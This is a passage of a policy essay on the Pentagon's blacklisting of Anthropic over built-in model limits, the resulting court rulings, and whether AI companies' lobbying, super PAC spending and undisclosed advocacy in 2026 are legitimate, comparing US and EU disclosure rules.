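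Full courts seldom agree to rehear a case. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), thinks the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling improve Anthropic's chances of a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

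### Refusing, restricting and being punished

A company can refuse the government by declining a contract, limiting a product's use by contract, or building limits into the product itself. People on both sides talk about Anthropic's "refusal" without distinguishing among these. The government can punish a company for any of them, and the rulings settle only some of these matters.

A company gains no control by declining a contract. Neither court said Anthropic had to sell to the Pentagon. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so these rulings don't settle whether the government could force a developer to supply a model or to train one without limits.

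A contractual limit is a promise by the buyer. If a commander breaks it, the software still works, and any legal dispute comes afterwards. Lin held that insisting on such a promise doesn't make a company an adversary. The D.C. Circuit's ruling is less clear on this, because Katsas relied on Anthropic's ability to enforce its limits through training. A company whose limits exist only in its contracts could argue that it isn't manipulating anything, but National Law Review's example of the unpaid bill suggests it might still lose.

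A limit built into a product gives the supplier more power, because the software may refuse when the commander has no alternative. The Pentagon's concern is strongest here, particularly if the supplier hides the limit. At the hearing in May, its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Disclosure and testing would address much of this concern, because commanders can plan around refusals they know about.

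Unless the full court changes the ruling, the Pentagon can treat built-in limits as a supply chain risk whatever the supplier's motive. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so Katsas's definition would cover OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, but the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms. In practice, the law therefore lets the secretary decide which companies' limits make them a risk.

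Losing a contract over its terms is normal in business, but the government went further. It barred Anthropic from other companies' Pentagon work, then from every federal agency, and finally from all business with military contractors. The D.C. Circuit upheld the bar on Pentagon work, and Judge Lin blocked the rest. Both courts agree that the government may not punish a company for what it says about AI policy, but they disagree about whether it did so here.

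### Whether a refusal sets national policy

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A veto would have stopped the military from doing something, but the Pentagon kept its policy of "any lawful use" and had a replacement contract within hours. Hegseth himself had told Amodei three days before the deadline that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from.

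Anthropic had more power than this suggests, because Claude was hard to replace. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove it. Lin cites press reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model around April, soon after Hegseth had declared the company a risk. When the maker of the best model refuses, the government can be left with a worse tool, or with the same tool later. The company therefore has some influence over the military's capabilities, but not over the rules that govern their use.

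The objection would be much stronger if every leading developer refused the same use. Then the Pentagon could not buy elsewhere, and the companies' shared terms would work like a law nobody had voted for. Congress could respond by changing the law or paying for a public model. In 2026, however, Anthropic's competitors were eager for the work.

The Pentagon can't easily argue both that Claude is replaceable and that blacklisting Anthropic was necessary. If other models are good enough, the Pentagon could have let the contract end, and if they aren't, the blacklist deprives American forces of the best one. The Pentagon's best answer is that Claude might come back into military systems through subcontractors. Lin found that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that ordinary purchasing rules seem able to deal with it.

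The blacklist may also affect companies that have not refused anything. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and more than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted it, worried about the government's actions. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A smaller supplier facing a loss on that scale would probably accept the Pentagon's terms without voicing its doubts.

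## When corporate advocacy for state policy is legitimate

The leading AI companies lobby Congress and the White House, and since 2025 their executives and investors have spent heavily on elections. American law protects almost all of this advocacy, but that doesn't settle whether it is legitimate. Advocacy is legitimate only if people who dislike the resulting policy still have good reason to accept how the company influenced it.

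### What American law protects

The main precedent is a dispute between railroads and truckers. By the 1950s trucks were taking long-distance freight from the railroads, and a group of eastern railroads hired a public relations firm to turn voters and state governments against the truckers. The firm wrote much of the material but made it look like the spontaneous opinion of independent people and civic groups. The railroads said they were warning the public about damaged roads and dangerous driving. The truckers said the railroads wanted to destroy a competitor, and blamed the campaign for the Pennsylvania governor's veto of a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads.

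In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961), truckers sued railroads that had secretly campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking. The truckers won at trial, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them. It held that a company does not violate the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, by asking for a law, even if it hopes the law will ruin a competitor, and that hiding the railroads' role made no difference. The justices reasoned that people often ask for laws that benefit them, and that silencing everyone with a stake would deprive the government of a valuable source of information. In 1965, the Court applied the same protection to lobbying of executive officials in *Pennington*, so lawyers call the rule the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. In 1972, the Court called the railroads' tactics unethical but described misrepresentations as "condoned in the political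 arena".

If OpenAI and Google jointly ask Congress to override state AI laws, a start-up ruined by the override can't sue them under antitrust law for asking. The Noerr doctrine protects the request but not a private agreement between competitors. That may be why OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection when companies share information, and the limits on AI that Altman proposed in November might need similar protection. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute calls for the Supreme Court to overrule Noerr because some courts have stretched it to cover bribery and false filings.

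In Citizens United v. FEC (2010), the Supreme Court held that the government may not limit what a corporation spends independently to support or oppose a candidate. The ruling opened the way for super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with a candidate. A company still may not give its own money to a federal candidate. Anthropic therefore set up a separate committee that passes on its employees' voluntary contributions, up to $5,000 each a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

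Eight of the nine justices in Citizens United also upheld disclosure rules. Super PACs must name their donors, but advocacy nonprofits usually don't have to, so when a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, voters may see only the nonprofit's name. Companies that lobby file quarterly reports on how much they spent, which issues they raised and which chambers or agencies they contacted, but they don't have to name the officials or say which side they took.

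### AI money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched in August 2025, wants a single light federal law to replace state rules. *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had earlier supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which failed in the Senate. The network's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish their safeguards and report safety incidents. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) quotes Leading the Future as saying that laws like his would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership".

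The network made its argument about the national interest mostly to journalists, and voters heard much less about China. It copied the cryptocurrency industry's successful 2024 method of advertising on whatever voters cared about, even if that meant never mentioning AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). One early advertisement called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "Trump conservative" and mentioned the race to beat China but not AI, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025). In Illinois, AI and crypto groups promised Democratic voters a fight against Trump, according to the Associated Press' *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026). When Melissa Bean won a primary there with about $1 million of AI money behind her, Leading the Future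 told reporters that Bean wanted a national framework that "helps us stay ahead of China".

Its main opponent is Public First, founded by two former members of Congress, one from each party, to support candidates who want stricter rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to the group's nonprofit arm, half in February and half in July. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) also spoke of keeping America ahead in the AI race through controls on chip exports. In July, Anthropic (2026) said the group could not use either gift to influence an election. This condition is weaker than it seems, because a group that receives $40 million for public education can spend more of its other money on candidates. Some of that other money came from people at Anthropic, including $1 million from Amodei, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

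The two networks opposed each other in Bores's Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.3 million against him and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million for him, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. An early attack warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", quoted in WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Other attacks tied him to Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto executive, whose super PAC had supported him in 2022. The pro-Bores side praised the RAISE Act by name, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Bores lost in June, 39% to 35%.

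Leading the Future lost donor support over that victory. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million because OpenAI employees objected so strongly, and that another donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

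After the election, NDTV Profit put Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more and Public First's at over $63 million. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. But many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats, and it lost all three of the competitive general election races it chose, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Most of Public First's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so neither record shows how many votes the money changed. The money also did not reliably buy agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to help elect Byron Donalds governor of Florida, and he came out in favour of state AI regulation.

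Gage's totals are lower because she counts only spending reported to federal election authorities. She finds $27.9 million on the industry's side and $44.4 million by groups that want stricter rules or less power for AI companies. Federal totals also leave out Meta, which focused on the states. It planned to put $45 million into its American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into a committee for California, where legislators had already passed some of the country's strictest AI laws.

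### Federal lobbying

Companies spend less on lobbying than on elections, but they lobby every year. Nvidia spent only $640,000 on lobbying in 2024. The table shows how much three companies have spent since then. The 2026 figures for Anthropic and OpenAI combine first-half totals from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) with third-quarter totals from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia's 2026 figure also comes from the Infobae article.

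| Company | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Anthropic | About $3 million | $5.6 million |
| OpenAI | About $3 million | $3.8 million |

Nvidia's figures aren't strictly comparable with OpenAI's and Anthropic's because it reports under a tax definition that also counts lobbying of state governments and appeals to the public. All three companies still spend less than the older technology companies. Google regularly spends over $3 million in a single quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Anthropic, which asks for stricter rules, has spent more on lobbying than OpenAI this year.

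### What could make influence legitimate

The most permissive view treats corporate advocacy as information and free speech. Its defenders hold that companies know things officials need, that listeners can allow for a speaker's interest, and that a government that could decide who may argue about policy would silence its critics. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes that last fear understandable. On this view, the remedy for a misleading company is for someone else to reply. But that works only if listeners know the company's interest and the company makes its claims in public.

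Other people object that money buys more political influence. The philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens with similar talent and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy, whatever their wealth. A company earns its money by selling products, not by persuading people of its politics, and a programmer who pays for Claude has not endorsed Anthropic's position on chips. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 1990, when it let Michigan restrict corporate election spending, but overruled that decision in Citizens United.

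Defenders answer that newspapers and celebrities have unequal influence too, and that voters can ignore advertisements. The 2026 results offer some support for this, since the side that spent more in the Bores race lost. The results are less reassuring about legislators, who may avoid legislating on AI for fear that $8 million in opposition spending would end their careers.

Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, judges corporate advocacy by the policies a company asks for. In his view, companies should be allowed to seek profit because competition between them tends to use resources efficiently. This happens only under certain conditions, such as buyers knowing what they are getting and firms paying for the harm they cause. Economists call it a market failure when those conditions do not hold. Heath argues that a company should not profit by exploiting or creating a market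 failure, even if the law allows it. He concludes that companies should not oppose regulation meant to correct market failures, and should not seek tariffs or other protection from competitors.

A developer whose faulty model would mostly harm outsiders therefore should not lobby against a rule that makes it pay for the harm. Nor should it lobby for a mandatory, expensive licence because smaller competitors could not afford one. But people disagree about which rules correct a market failure and which only add costs, and a company can nearly always persuade itself that a rule it dislikes only adds costs. Because Heath's standard is about efficiency, it also gives little help in deciding how much growth to give up for military security, which is what many competitiveness claims are about.

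Business ethics scholars Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo favour a larger political role for companies. In articles from 2007 onwards, they argued that globalisation has left governments unable to regulate much of what multinationals do, and that companies already fill the gap, for example by setting labour standards for their suppliers. They want companies to accept this role and earn legitimacy through open discussion with the people affected. Frontier AI seems to fit their description, since developers wrote safety rules for their own models before any legislature did.

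Waheed Hussain and Jeffrey Moriarty replied in 2018 that Scherer and Palazzo have accountability backwards. They think a democracy should treat a company as a functionary that carries out tasks and answers to the public. They object that Scherer and Palazzo make it one of the supervisors, although it represents nobody who might be harmed. Hussain and Moriarty would keep companies out of policymaking and give their seats to organisations that represent the people affected. Both pairs were writing mainly about bodies in which companies and campaigners set standards together, but their disagreement also applies to AI policy. By Hussain and Moriarty's standard, Zuckerberg should not have drafted the accord that Trump reached with developers, even if his draft was good.

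Their position on who should decide is persuasive, but applying it strictly would deprive officials of a lot of information. A functionary can answer its supervisors' questions, but in AI the developer may be the only one who knows which questions to ask.

### One claim made in four ways

Suppose a developer believes that a mandatory 30-day test before each release would eliminate much of the country's lead over China, and has engineering logs that show the delay.

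There is little objectionable about a company filing a public comment under its own name with the logs attached, since competitors and critics can check the figures and respond. A small charity can file a comment too, though it may not be able to afford engineers to support it. Even Hussain and Moriarty should accept the company's filing, because the company is reporting to its supervisors. Heath might still object that the company is wrong to oppose the rule, even with accurate numbers, if the test corrects a real market failure and the company only wants to escape it. The company could instead submit the same logs and ask for a faster test.

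Now suppose the company's chief executive gives the same argument and figures to the president in a private call. Nobody who could correct him is listening, so the case for advocacy as information is much weaker. Far fewer people can reach a president than can submit a comment, which makes the inequality worse. The public still can't tell, for example, who said what in the reported calls before Trump postponed his executive order in May. Some private calls are plainly right. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model should tell the government before the public, as Amazon did in June. But that reason covers urgent facts, and an argument against a general rule can nearly always wait for a public reply. Publishing a note of the call within a few days would remove much of the objection.

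The company could instead pay for advertisements by a group that conceals its donors. Everyone can hear the argument and answer it, but they don't know who paid for it. A voter who would discount a developer's warning may take the same words from "concerned citizens" at face value, which is presumably why the company hides its role. The railroads in Noerr used this tactic, and the decision protects it from antitrust liability.

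In a recent example, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 social media personalities were probably paid to share articles, many of them favourable to the AI industry. One article praised the H200 decision as a way "to ensure American AI dominance". The investigation traced the links to a marketing firm but did not establish who hired it, and Nvidia may not have been involved. Most of the posts did not disclose any payment, so their readers had no indication that there was a payer to identify.

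Secrecy is defensible when it protects people from retaliation, but large companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI seem unlikely to need that protection. In 1958 the Supreme Court let the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, withhold its membership lists from the state of Alabama because exposed members had faced threats and lost their jobs. Companies can also suffer for their opinions, as Anthropic did if Judge Lin is right, but a large company has lawyers, shareholders and a public platform, all of which Anthropic used.

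When a company campaigns openly to defeat the legislator who wrote the testing rule, voters can know both the argument and who is making it, but the company is also threatening every other legislator. Defenders of free speech can say that voters still decide and that the advertisements tell them something about the candidate. This defence fits the early attack on Bores, which criticised his law, but not the advertisements about Bankman-Fried, which told voters nothing about safety rules. For Hussain and Moriarty the case is simple, because a functionary is helping to choose its own supervisor. Heath's verdict depends on whether the RAISE Act corrects a market failure. If it does, spending millions to punish its author is one of the clearest breaches of his standard a company could commit.

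The same objection applies to spending to elect a legislator. A company that pays to get a friendly author of AI laws elected to Congress is also helping to choose its supervisor, so the $15 million spent for Bores needs a defence as much as the $8.3 million spent against him.

### Disclosure in America and Europe

Disclosure rules can't give everyone an equal voice, but they can fix some of the problems that arise when a company speaks privately or under another name. The United States and the European Union differ most on those cases.

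| Form of advocacy | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment | The agency usually publishes it | The European Commission publishes feedback on its proposals |
| Private approach to a senior official | The company's report names the agency, not the official or the message; an executive who seldom lobbies need not register | Commissioners and Commission managers may hold planned meetings only with registered lobbyists and must publish them; a spontaneous call can escape the rule |
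| Advertising through a group | An advocacy nonprofit can usually keep its donors secret | Since October 2025, paid political advertising, including advertising about legislation, must name the sponsor and whoever controls it |
| Spending against a legislator | Super PACs may spend without limit but must report their donors | Member states set the rules; some, such as France, ban company donations to candidates |

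The OECD's nonbinding lobbying principles, revised in 2024, ask governments to disclose who tries to influence a decision, on whose behalf and with what aim. They also cover indirect influence, such as campaigns run through think tanks, nonprofits or social media. American law falls well short of this standard on disclosure of private calls and hidden funders. Europe comes closer, but its lobbying register rests on an agreement between the EU's institutions and covers national governments only in part, and its main penalty is removal from the register.

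American governments could require most of this disclosure without limiting anyone's right to speak. Congress could make advocacy groups name their large donors when they advertise about a bill, and a president could publish a log of calls from companies about pending rules. Courts would examine a donor law closely. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their main donors to the state, though it has been more willing to uphold disclosure rules for elections.

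### Asking for stricter rules

Many people think a company deserves a more sympathetic hearing when it asks for more regulation of itself than when it asks for less. Anthropic defended its February donation on these grounds, saying that effective governance means more scrutiny of companies like itself.

There are good arguments for treating corporate advocacy for stricter rules differently from advocacy against them. A company that asks for a costly rule is arguing against its short-term interest, which makes its claim more credible. Heath's standard also supports such advocacy if the rule makes developers pay for harm they would otherwise leave to others. American institutions also make it easier to block a law than to pass one. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so money spent on preventing a law achieves more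 than money spent on passing it. The public also leans towards stricter rules. In a CNBC survey cited by UA.News, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress acts, and 32% did not. Money spent supporting a popular position at least does not help a minority overrule the majority.

The opposing view is that asking for stricter rules doesn't make corporate advocacy more legitimate. As Stigler pointed out, a company may want regulation because it holds back competitors. The argument from political equality also applies whatever a company wants. If $8 million from investors is too much influence in a Manhattan primary, so is $15 million from the other side. Public support for a company's position doesn't settle the question either, because a majority that already agrees with the company needs its money less. Finally, an official would have to decide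 which advocacy counts as asking for stricter rules. Export controls, for example, restrict Nvidia but help Anthropic. The official would therefore be choosing whose speech to favour, which the First Amendment forbids.

The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about how much to believe a company and the other is about what it should be allowed to do. A senator may reasonably find one developer more believable than another, but the law should give neither extra privileges. Leading the Future and Public First both have affiliated nonprofits that can keep donors' names from the public, so voters have the same reason to ask both who is funding them.
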